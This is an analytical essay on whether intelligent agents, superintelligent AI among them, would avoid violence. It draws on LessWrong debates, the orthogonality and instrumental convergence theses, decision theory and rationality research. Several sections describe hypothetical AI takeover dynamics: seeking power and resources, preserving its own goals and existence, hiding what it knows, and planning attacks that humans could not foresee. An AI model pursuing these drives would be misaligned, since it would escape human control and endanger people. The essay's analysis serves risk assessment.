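# Rationality, Intelligence and Success, and Whether Highly Capable Agents Would Avoid Violence

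## The argument and the terms it uses

People who doubt that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous often argue that an agent clever enough to threaten humanity would also see that killing and threatening people is a poor way to get things. On this view, agents resort to violence when they have misjudged something. The argument applies to any agent, whether a person, a state or a machine. It matters most for a possible superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, because people might not be able to stop such a system once it turned hostile.

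Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence brings success, and it does so by way of accurate beliefs about the world.
2. Accurate beliefs about the world show that violence rarely pays.
3. An agent that wants to succeed avoids methods it knows to be poor.
4. So a highly capable agent would avoid violence.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, at least for an agent that is rational in the sense given below, so the argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. Premise 1, that intelligence succeeds through accurate beliefs, is a claim about minds. Premise 2, that violence rarely benefits an agent, is a claim about the agent's circumstances, such as how strong its opponents are, who would punish it, and what it could get by asking. It may therefore be true for some agents and not others. It also leaves room for violence in the rare cases where attacking would benefit the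 agent, and a single attack by a superintelligence might be disastrous.

### Two discussions on LessWrong

*On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality*, posted in December 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, discusses both halves of the argument together. In the post, alyssavance granted that general intelligence gave humans power over other species and that science gave Western Europe power over other civilisations, but denied that the same held for one person trying to get things done in 2009, since plenty of people, such as Hitler, reach their goals with wildly mistaken beliefs. The post uses violence to illustrate how much depends on scale. Before nuclear weapons, states often settled disputes by armed conflict, whereas a person who tried this with a neighbour would achieve nothing and go to prison.

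The author could have made more of that illustration. A head of state and a suburban householder might have equally accurate beliefs and still reach opposite conclusions about violence, because the householder lives under a police force and the head of state does not. In the comments, taw objected that Europe won its empires through disease, organised violence and divide-and-rule politics, and alyssavance replied that the Europeans had relied mainly on military power. On either account, violence helped Europe win its empires, which are the leading example of intelligence bringing success.

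In early March 2012, a commenter named SingularityUtopia insisted that violence is itself unintelligent, in the comments under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the first post in a series on AI strategy. Another commenter, asr, answered with the example of Stalin, who worked long hours, had an excellent eye for detail, seemed by all accounts smart, and was willing to have millions of people murdered. asr suggested that the usual words for intelligent violence are "ruthless" and "cunning".

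SingularityUtopia replied that cunning is not intelligence. Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had been cunning too, SingularityUtopia argued, but their deaths showed how unintelligent their cunning was, since it is very stupid to die when technology is about to make people immortal. SingularityUtopia added that a truly intelligent Stalin would have arranged to have his body frozen for later revival. Someone pointed out that the first proposal for doing this dates from 1962, nine years after Stalin's death, and said that SingularityUtopia was using "intelligent" to mean "would make the same decisions SingularityUtopia would make in that context". SingularityUtopia disagreed and said that intelligence is about survival. By that standard, Einstein, Bohr, Turing and Hilbert were not intelligent either, because none of them had himself frozen. The exchange ended with advice to stop using the word and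 say what one meant by it.

It was good advice, because if "intelligent" already includes "peaceful", then intelligent agents are peaceful by definition, and we learn nothing about how a machine that can outplan every general will behave. Anyone worried about the machine could call it cunning instead and have the same worry. Defining intelligence as survival is a little less blatant but has the same fault, because it builds a particular goal into the description of an ability. It also doesn't guarantee peace, since killing a rival sometimes helps the killer survive. Stalin, who had rivals killed and died in power at 74, would count as fairly intelligent by this definition.

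### Definitions that leave the question open

In this report, intelligence means the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many kinds of situations. The definition does not specify an agent's goals or methods. IQ scores measure something narrower, and only in humans, so evidence about them may not apply to intelligence in this broader sense.

Rationality has two parts. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that match the world and holding them with the right degree of confidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an introductory essay, assigns logic and probability theory to epistemic rationality and decision theory to instrumental rationality. It gives priority to instrumental rationality, arguing that the point of having true beliefs is to get what one wants. It also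 mentions people the author knows who would get more of what they want by studying rationality less and working on their social skills.

Decision theory puts the two parts into one formula. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability the agent gives to each outcome if it takes the action, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Epistemic rationality improves P. Instrumental rationality picks the action with the highest total. U comes from the agent's goals, and better information about the world does not by itself change it. Much of the dispute below is about whether that last sentence is true.

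Success means achieving one's own goals, whatever they are. Income, rank and victory are proxies for success, and for some people they are bad ones. A hermit who wants solitude and has it is successful. In a comment on the 2009 post, Scott Alexander objected that talk of "generic success" is either meaningless or relies on unstated cultural assumptions. His objection applies directly to premise 1. Whether accurate beliefs are the best route to success depends on the agent's goals.

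Violence means killing, injuring or destroying to get one's way. Coercion means getting one's way by threatening harm, whether or not the harm follows, or by taking something through superior force. The two need separate names because an agent can avoid violence and still coerce everyone around it. A robber who gets a wallet just by showing a gun has coerced the victim without violence. Another commenter under alyssavance's post, billswift, described gaining personal power as getting other people to work for you by whatever means costs least, and listed fraud, wages and coercion among those means. An agent choosing on that basis would switch between paying people and coercing them depending on which cost less.

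### The moral version of the argument

The numbered argument is prudential. Its claim is that violence does not benefit an agent, so it gives the agent no reason to refrain when violence would be beneficial. People often pair it with a moral argument that a truly wise agent would see that killing is wrong and would refrain even when killing would benefit it.

This is an old idea with serious defenders. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, held that nobody does wrong knowingly. Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. A present-day defender needs three steps: there are moral truths; a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, much as it would discover truths of mathematics; and an agent that sees an act to be wrong thereby has some motive not to do it. Philosophers call the last step moral internalism. The view fits part of ordinary experience, since people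 sometimes give up a grudge or an ambition after thinking hard about it. It also fits the distinction between instrumental and general intelligence that Häggström (2021) examines in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching given goals, while general intelligence would include the capacity to reason about anything, including goals and ethics. A defender may say that a machine that can think about everything can surely consider whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

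The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea to Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. It infers that a highly intelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips or compute digits of pi will not decide that the goal is silly and turn to art or human happiness. In the formula, the system's P will be excellent but its U will be unchanged.

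The machine could also reflect on U, but it would need some standard for judging the result. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the case of a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Until it switches, it can judge the change only by how many paperclips will result, and by that standard switching looks like a mistake. The machine may understand human ethics perfectly well and still treat it as a fact about humans. To rebut this reply, a defender of the moral argument has to show that moral truths motivate any mind that understands them, whatever that mind wanted beforehand, which is the internalist step that critics reject.

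The same 2020 paper distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. In the weak version, nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper gives counterexamples only to the strong version. The weak version is enough here, because if high intelligence and hostility can occur together in even one environment, then intelligence alone does not guarantee decency.

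The main objection to the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and values come together in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for this reason. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive and well, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This seems right about animals, but it gives the moral argument limited support, because the value evolution built in is the organism's own survival and flourishing, which wolves value too. The objection is stronger as a claim about likelihood. An AI system that learns its abilities from human writing may also learn some human values, and the orthogonality thesis does not rule this out because it is about what is possible.

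The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) also distinguished what is possible from what is likely. He was answering a list of claims by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, including that AIs are not "automatically nice" and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is, including humans. He thought worry would require a non-trivial chance of AIs being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible only because governments would build such systems on purpose. So the orthogonality thesis removes one reason to feel reassured, but it is not enough by itself to justify alarm.

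### Why harmless goals might still lead to conflict

A second thesis, which Bostrom named instrumental convergence, is that many final goals share the same intermediate steps. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if it continues to exist, keeps its goals intact, improves its abilities and controls more resources. If the thesis is right, most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue these things, and they could harm people without hating them. In the version Caplan was answering, people are made of atoms that a paperclip maker could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan agreed with this too. A reader named John then asked why it would take a malevolent government to make a dangerous AI, when an ordinary goal and a careless design seemed to be enough. Caplan still did not believe that AIs would rapidly become far more capable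 than humans.

Several philosophers think the thesis claims too much. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an analysis by J. Dmitri Gallow, who asked what follows if an agent's desires are picked at random. He found only a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, and he saw no reason to give better than even odds that it will promote its own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading informal arguments for the thesis and the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but notes that the idea predicts little in the many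 situations where no option clearly gives more power than the others. The idea predicts more where an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

Even in its strongest form, instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to want resources but does not determine whether the agent will trade for them or take them. Answering that question requires returning to premise 2 and to how greater capability affects an agent's reasons for attacking.

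Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose an agent gains 100 if it attacks and wins, loses 100 if it attacks and fails, and gets 20 by leaving the other side alone. With a probability *p* of winning, attacking is worth 200*p* − 100, which beats 20 only when *p* is above 0.6. Now take an agent whose true chance is 0.3 but who believes it is 0.7. It expects 40 from attacking, and attacks, when the real figure is −40. Correct its beliefs and it stays at home. This is the violence that the argument has in mind, and better judgement does remove it. (Better judgement also removes mistaken restraint. An agent with a true chance of 0.7 who believed it was 0.5 would have kept the peace until someone corrected it.)

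But intelligence, as defined above, is the ability to find actions that work, and some of those actions are attacks. If the first agent becomes capable enough to raise its true chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, attacking is now worth 80, and its beliefs are as accurate as before. More capability removes the violence that rests on mistakes and makes more of the remaining violence succeed. It may also raise the return from leaving others alone above 20, if a cleverer agent finds better deals. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether that return or the return from attacking rises faster as capability grows.

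## What intelligence adds besides accurate beliefs

Premise 1 of the argument is that intelligence brings success through accurate beliefs. People who rely on this premise often mean that intelligence brings success only in this way, and there is a good case for that. An agent applying the expected-utility formula uses its probabilities and values to compare the actions on its list. If the list and the values stay fixed, the agent can improve only its probabilities. So when two agents have the same values and options and both calculate correctly, the one that does better on average must have more accurate probabilities.

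### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in a three-page note in 1967, in response to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle. A gambler could work out the chances of a horse called Eclipse from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both answers are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, anyone would rather use the second answer when betting.

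Good's answer was that better-informed bets pay more. Suppose an agent has to choose an action and can first make a free observation with possible results *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. Good showed that

Σ P(*e*ₖ) × max EU(*a* | *e*ₖ) ≥ max EU(*a*).

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it picks one action without looking at the result. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still take the same action whatever it sees. It is strictly larger unless a single action would be best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing tax rules. If it picks the best rules for each American state separately, total income will be at least as high as under any one set of rules for the whole country.

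Before Good, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the statistician Leonard Savage had published one in 1954. Torsell names another predecessor, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 used repeated bets to argue that a better-informed bettor can expect to gain at least as much as a worse-informed one.

Suppose action A yields 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while action B yields 60 either way. The chance of rain is one half, so A is worth 50 on average and the agent should take B. With a perfect forecast, the agent takes A for 100 half the time and B for 60 the other half. The average is 80, so the forecast is worth 20. If the forecast is right only 80% of the time, A is worth 80 after a forecast of rain and B is still worth 60 after a forecast of dry weather. The average is then 70, so this forecast is worth 10.

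The theorem holds only if the observation is free, meaning that the agent gives up nothing for it, including time and other opportunities, and if making the observation doesn't change the events that the agent is betting on. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* lists three more conditions: the agent is sure that it will take the best action once it has looked, its preferences over outcomes stay the same, and it updates its beliefs by the standard rule, which makes its new probability for a hypothesis equal to its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has learned. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, loosened the last condition a little by extending the result to evidence that the agent is not certain of. The gain is also only an expected one, so a tip about a horse may still mislead the person who listens to it.

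Ahmed and Salow think even the careful version can fail. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and sixty positions, which a person can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a person who glances at it can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before the person looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth 60 cents. After the glance, two of the three possible positions are even, so the person buys the bet on even and loses, because 53 is odd. The same happens at every position, so anyone who looks will buy a losing bet.

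Ahmed and Salow argue that the observer can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, so she can't make use of the fact that the true position is always the middle one. One objection to the example is that real observers would put most of their confidence near the middle, in which case looking would help. The example also depends on a disputed account of what people learn from an inexact look, and few decisions closely resemble it. For an ordinary agent choosing from a fixed list of options, Good's theorem gives premise 1 about as much support as one could ask for.

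### A better option instead of a better forecast

This example assumes a fixed list of actions, but an agent can also do better by finding new ones. Suppose another agent is better at searching for actions and finds C, which yields 90 whether or not it rains. It gets 90 without a forecast, which is more than the first agent got with a perfect one. If it also has a perfect forecast, it takes A when rain is coming and C otherwise, and averages 95.

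| | Options A and B | Options A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 60 | 90 |
| Perfect forecast | 80 | 95 |

The agents have equally accurate beliefs about the weather in each row. The difference between the columns comes from search. Finding C also makes information less valuable: a perfect forecast is now worth 5 instead of 20, and the 80% forecast is worth nothing, because C is the best choice whatever it predicts. (Other numbers would favour the forecast. If C paid only 65, finding it would add 5 and a perfect forecast would then add 17.5.)

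A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that finding C is also gaining a true belief. Before the search, the agent didn't know there was an action that yields 90 whatever the weather, and now it does. Savage's version of decision theory, which Good used, even builds in this knowledge. Torsell explains that its set of actions contains every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, so an agent in that model has C on its list from the start and never has to search. An agent that overlooks C falls short of the ideal. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a forum post about how to act when some possibilities have not occurred to you, treats this sort of oversight as a limit on computation. It argues that what then remains is ordinary uncertainty, which ordinary probabilities can handle.

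The reply works, but it makes the claim nearly empty, because it is hard to think of a mental achievement that "only through accurate beliefs" would then exclude. If finding an option counts as gaining an accurate belief about which actions exist and what they do, then so does coming up with any invention or good plan. The inventors of the transistor came to believe, correctly, that a certain arrangement of materials would amplify a current, and a better general has more accurate beliefs about which manoeuvres win.

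The broad reading also no longer supports the case against violence. A burglar who works out how to open a safe has gained a true belief. The original argument relied on the idea that an agent with accurate beliefs will notice the police, the alarm and the angry neighbours. If accurate beliefs also include knowing every action that would work, they include knowing how to get past the police and the alarm.

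### What a losing chess player doesn't know

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board and know the rules, but they still have to compute what follows from those facts. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, begins with two chess programs about to play each other. They agree that they know the rules. The rules determine whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must already know the answer and have no reason to play. They wrongly assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The game has far too many branches for either program to search to the end.

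Human players have the same trouble on a smaller scale. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes making a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain afterwards that the opponent's bishop move leaves two possible replies, both of which lose. None of the steps would be new to the losing player, who knew how a bishop moves. Schwarz calls this a failure of access rather than ignorance, meaning that the player had all the information but had not put it together in time to use it.

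More facts about the board would not have helped the losing player, but more ability to work out consequences would have. It doesn't matter much here whether we also say that the player falsely believed the move was safe. Schwarz questions that description by asking what sort of situation the player would then have had in mind. It could be one in which the bishop couldn't move, or one in which its move was no threat, but neither seems right.

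*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 observation that the rules of logic permit a very large number of next steps at each stage of a proof. Turing wrote that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both may be sound. A footling reasoner might have accurate beliefs but get nothing done because it spends all day deriving truths that nobody needs.

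### Planning, speed, skill, self-control and persuasion

Looking further ahead is another kind of search. Suppose two chess players both know that a pawn is undefended. The one who thinks one move ahead takes it, while the one who thinks three moves ahead may see that taking it loses the queen. The number of possible plans grows quickly with depth, so an agent with ten choices at each of five steps has 100,000 plans to compare. Deeper planning supports the conclusion that highly capable agents would avoid violence in one way, because a shortsighted attacker may overlook retaliation that comes months later. But an attacker that can foresee retaliation can also look for ways to prevent it.

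Speed matters because thinking takes time, and delay usually has a downside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that every agent with a body has limited memory and processing, though philosophers disagree about whether standards of rationality should make allowances for these limits. Icard measured the trade-off between thinking more and deciding sooner in a simulation where artificial agents faced randomly generated decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, each agent drew a fixed number of samples from a model of its situation, which is a bit like imagining how things might turn out. Each sample lost the agent 1.5 points on average.

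After a deduction for each sample drawn, agents that drew two or three samples averaged 67.4, while agents that drew nine averaged only 61.1. Without the deduction, the averages are about 70.4 for two samples and 74.6 for nine, so the extra samples improved the agents' choices, but by less than the added deduction. Icard's best agent first checked how large the deduction per sample was and then decided how many to draw. It averaged 68.5, even after a further deduction for checking.

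With the same figures, if a faster mind took half as long to draw each sample, the best fixed number of samples would rise to four and the average to about 69.8. That improvement is not huge, but it requires no change to the agent's model of the world. In a contest, speed can matter much more, because an agent that finishes thinking first can act before the other side has decided anything.

The agent then has to carry out its plan. Two surgeons may know the same anatomy and choose the same operation, but the one with steadier hands is more likely to succeed. In the formula, skill changes the actual chance that an action succeeds, which accurate beliefs only reflect. Steady hands are not part of intelligence as this report defines it, but many tasks consist almost entirely of thinking. Writing a program or adjusting an offer during a negotiation requires finding one small good action after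 another, so a more intelligent agent will tend to be better at both choosing and carrying out such plans.

Self-control helps an agent act on the beliefs it already has. A smoker may know the risks in detail, want above all to live to ninety, and still light another cigarette. More accurate beliefs would not help this smoker much. Good's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent will act on what it learns. Self-control probably belongs with instrumental rationality rather than intelligence, because the smoker has already found the better action and fails to take it. People who expect intelligent agents to be peaceful can fairly point to self-control, since someone who hits a stranger in a bar and regrets it an hour later needed restraint more than information. But self-control also helps people carry out planned violence, such as a poisoning that requires waiting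 for the right opportunity.

Persuasion gets results by changing what other people believe or want. A good persuader needs accurate beliefs about the listener, but the message can be false. Skill at persuasion could make violence less attractive, since an agent that can get what it wants by persuading people has less reason to fight for it. But the people it persuades may end up worse off, as victims of fraud do.

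### Cases where accuracy does harm

Accurate beliefs are helpful, but they can be a disadvantage in dealings with other agents. In George Akerlof's example of the used-car market, the buyer knows that the dealer can tell which cars are bad, and may therefore refuse to buy at all. Dealers usually solve this with warranties, but Wheeler points out that trade could also recover if the dealer knew as little as the buyer.

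He illustrates this with a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which goes roughly as follows. Ann can trust Ben or protect herself. Ben can play safe or pick one of two gambles, one good and one bad, and at first he can't tell them apart. If Ann trusts him and he plays safe, each gets 2. If she trusts him and he gambles, she gets nothing, and he gets 3 from the good gamble or nothing from the bad one. If Ann protects herself, she gets 1 whatever happens and Ben gets at most 1.5.

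While Ben doesn't know which gamble is good, a gamble is worth 1.5 to him when Ann trusts him, so he plays safe. Ann can work this out, so she trusts him and each gets 2. If Ben learns which gamble is good and Ann knows he has learned it, she protects herself because he will certainly take that gamble. His payoff then falls to 1.5 or less, so he should refuse the information even if it is free.

But Ben is harmed because Ann knows he is informed. If he could learn the answer in secret, she would still trust him and he would get 3. So the case for strategic ignorance is weaker for an agent that is good at hiding what it knows, as an agent much more capable than everyone around it probably would be.

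Osborne held that free information can be unwelcome only in games, since a person deciding alone can always ignore it. Wheeler disagrees, using the example of someone who would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the World Cup, but would not sell the same ticket for less than 90. This person has a range of probabilities for a German win instead of a single number, and Wheeler argues that free information can be unwelcome to such a person even when deciding alone. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simpler case. You plan to read a crime novel, and somebody offers to tell you who did it. You decline, because without suspense the novel would be less fun than a biography, and you would read the biography instead.

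The economist Thomas Schelling described a more dangerous exception, in which being visibly irrational can help. Suppose an extortionist demands 30 from you, and in a fight you would lose 50 and he would lose 20. If you are known to weigh your losses, you will pay, and others may make the same demand. But if you are known to fight over any insult, however much you lose, he can expect to lose 20 and gain nothing, so he leaves you alone. Your bad temper saves you 30, but only because you are ready to use violence when doing so would be foolish.

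The example shows that an agent can profit from being unable to make the sensible choice later, and more information would not give it that inability. There are a few objections to also treating the example as a point against accuracy. You can commit yourself without any false beliefs. The standard illustration in Schelling's tradition is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, and that driver can see the road perfectly well. The trick also relies on the extortionist having an accurate belief about your temper. And when two people with bad tempers meet, they may end up in a fight that leaves them both worse off.

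Self-deception is the third case. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A job candidate who falsely claims to be the best may give himself away by hesitating or sweating if he knows he is lying, but he has nothing to hide if he believes the claim. If Trivers is right, natural selection has sometimes favoured false beliefs over true ones.

He may be wrong. Many flattering beliefs may be mistakes that serve no purpose. False confidence also has drawbacks, most obviously for someone who misjudges their chances of winning a fight. Even if the theory holds for people, it gives little reason to expect self-deception in a machine that communicates by text. The theory depends on lying being hard work with visible symptoms, and an agent that could lie without showing it could keep its accurate beliefs and still deceive everyone.

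### How much thinking can achieve

Some sceptics accept that intelligence does more than improve beliefs but doubt that its combined effects are large. They argue that the world limits what anyone can achieve by thinking. A particle accelerator can run only so many experiments in a day, and if the next advance in physics depends on a shipment of niobium, even a brilliant physicist has to wait for it. They also note that the number of working physicists has grown enormously since 1950 without a matching increase in discoveries on the scale of general relativity.

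Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, makes the point more exact. If a share *x* of a job's time can't be reduced, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 1/*x* times as fast. Suppose a project needs ten months of thinking and ten one-month experiments, run one after another. The experiments take half the time, so even instant thought would only make the project twice as fast.

That calculation assumes that a better thinker would need the same ten experiments. One who chose them well might need only three, and could then finish in three months, between six and seven times faster than before. So the dispute is partly about how many experiments good judgement can replace, and nobody knows that in general. The number probably varies a lot between subjects. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, while testing whether a drug prevents dementia takes years because the disease develops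 slowly.

Luck is another reason for doubt. If a general wins four battles in a row, each of which looked even beforehand, he may be a genius, but one in sixteen ordinary generals would do the same by chance. If half of all generals were geniuses who never lose, the chance that this one was a genius would be about 94%, but if only one in a hundred were, it would be about 14%. Successful people tend to credit their abilities, and their record is often too short to show whether they are right.

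Success also depends on resources and position. A king may leave the throne to the cleverest of his ten sons, but in a country of a hundred million people, many subjects are cleverer and are never considered. A gifted trader working alone may earn less than a mediocre one at a bank with billions to invest. Power among people often depends on such advantages, although people with higher IQ scores do earn somewhat more on average.

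Evidence from humans may not tell us much about minds that differ by more than people do. Even the least clever general is far better at commanding armies than any chimpanzee. Humans got guns and money by thinking, and other animals have neither, so comparing only humans might wrongly suggest that intelligence hardly matters next to them. But humans got them by working together over many generations, which is why alyssavance refused to apply the lesson to individuals. A machine that could run many copies of itself and remember everything might have more in common with a civilisation than with an individual.

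*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a chess game against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Most people would lose to him even if he started without one of his rooks. Better thinking can therefore make up for fewer resources, and the bigger the gap in ability, the more pieces the stronger player can give away. But Carlsen would lose to an ordinary player if he were missing enough pieces, and no amount of talent would save him if he had only a king.

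Some games also have a limit beyond which extra intelligence doesn't help. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play in draughts (checkers) ends in a draw, so a person who followed the computer's solution from the first move could not lose to any superintelligence. The world seems more like a game in which players can keep inventing new pieces, so extra intelligence may stay useful for longer than it does in draughts, though this is a guess about the future based on the past.

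The same website says that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Advanced aliens, for example, could not give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But we could not tell in advance whether their estimate would be too high or too low, because they would have allowed for anything we could think of. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to someone who can't predict any of the ways in which its beliefs are wrong, and instrumentally efficient relative to someone who can't predict any of the ways in which its actions fall short of its goals. At chess, Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish.

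If a superintelligence were efficient relative to us, we could rule out any attack that we can see would fail, because it would see that too. This is the strongest remaining part of the original argument. We could not rule out attacks that we haven't thought of. The need for experiments, luck and a shortage of resources would limit those attacks, and an agent that can't rehearse a plan has a good reason to be cautious about it. But someone who has tried and failed to think of a successful attack has considered only a small part of the possibilities that a better searcher could cover.

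## What studies of people show about intelligence, rationality and success

Psychologists can test parts of premise 1 by giving the same people an intelligence test and a set of reasoning problems, then comparing both scores with how their lives go. Nearly all of this evidence concerns IQ-type scores rather than intelligence in the broader sense.

### Clever people who reason badly

Isaac Newton experimented with alchemy, and Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, searched for fairies. In 1993 the psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argued that IQ tests leave out a large part of good thinking, giving examples of problems that intelligent people get wrong.

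In one test question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people are asked how much the ball costs. Many people, including many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, answer 10 pence. But then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20, so the right answer is 5 pence. The students could all do the sum, but those who answered 10 pence didn't check the first answer that came to mind.

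Another problem depends more on knowledge. A virus infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The right answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 50 false ones. The most common answer is 95%.

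Stanovich and West reported that scores on problems like these correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring those figures gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 4% to 12%. Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's own opinion, had almost no relation to intelligence among university students. Stanovich told Orbiter, in *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, that the same was true of the bias blind spot, which is noticing other people's biases but not one's own.

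The result on myside bias weakens the argument that intelligence prevents violence by correcting mistakes. Someone deciding whether to start a fight has to judge evidence about their own side, and intelligence seems to help people least with that kind of judgment.

However, universities select students partly for ability, so IQ scores in these samples vary less than in the general population, while other differences remain. This lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction. A correlation of 0.6 in the whole population would be only about 0.35 among students whose scores are half as spread out. Stanovich and West said that large gaps between intelligence and rationality remained after they corrected for this, but range restriction is still a good reason to look at wider samples.

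### Measuring rationality directly

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak later built a test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), and presented it in a 2016 book. Stanovich described the test in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, by Coert Visser. The test has 20 subtests. Some measure epistemic rationality, such as whether people are overconfident or ignore how common something is. Others measure instrumental rationality, such as whether people give up too much in the long run for a quick reward. Four subtests cover beliefs that get in the way of clear thinking, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories.

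People who do well on one rationality subtest tend to do well on others, but the correlations are weaker than those between the parts of an IQ test. A single common factor accounts for about 31% of the variation in scores. Stanovich doesn't think it matters much how strongly the subtests correlate. He compares rationality to driving skill, which includes braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road, whether or not the same drivers are good at all three.

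The most damaging criticism is based on the test's own results. Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, pointed out that the CART correlates at 0.695 with a short set of verbal tests like those in IQ batteries, so the two share about 48% of their variation. (Ritchie also wrote "over two thirds", but this seems to be a slip.) He argued that anyone offering a new test has to show that it predicts something important that IQ doesn't. Stanovich had told Visser that this was never the aim, and that rational thinking deserved measuring in its own right.

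Ritchie's demand is fair if the purpose is to predict how people's lives turn out. But premise 1 also depends on whether a person can have more intelligence than rationality, or the reverse, and a correlation of 0.695 is low enough to allow that. Random error in the scores explains some of the difference between 0.695 and a perfect correlation, though probably not all of it. Correcting for the CART's own unreliability, using the figure Stanovich gave Visser, raises the correlation only to about 0.75.

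In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 adults, about half of whom had been to college. Using a statistical method meant to remove measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and general intelligence. A model that treated the two as identical fitted the data much worse.

Their measure of rationality was narrow, however. In one task, people saw four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and chose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but people often pick the 4. The average score on ten such problems was 0.74. The researchers also dropped a task resembling the virus problem, because people who did better on everything else did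 worse on it. The remaining tasks mostly measured reasoning about probability.

*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between intelligence and scores on a seven-question test of the bat-and-ball type. Estimates of this kind of correlation range from almost zero to about 0.7, depending on the problems and the people tested. According to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, nearly all the research on whether rationality is one ability or several has used too few tasks, some of them unreliable. A very intelligent person will probably reason better than average, but may still be badly wrong about something important.

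### Do good decision habits lead to better lives?

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff studied this question in 2007 with a test of adult decision-making competence. One question asks whether you would keep eating a large dessert you had ordered after discovering that you were full. Another asks for your chance of having a car accident next year and, separately, your chance of driving without one. The two answers should add up to 100%.

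The researchers also asked 360 people in Pittsburgh which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the previous ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. They counted only outcomes that could have happened to each person, so people who had never flown got no credit for never missing a flight. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* reports that decision-making competence correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test made up of pattern puzzles, at 0.50 with reading comprehension, and at 0.29 with avoiding bad outcomes.

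The last figure means that competence accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) report in *Decision-Making Competence* that the link remained after they controlled for the two ability tests, social class and demographics, but don't give its size after those controls.

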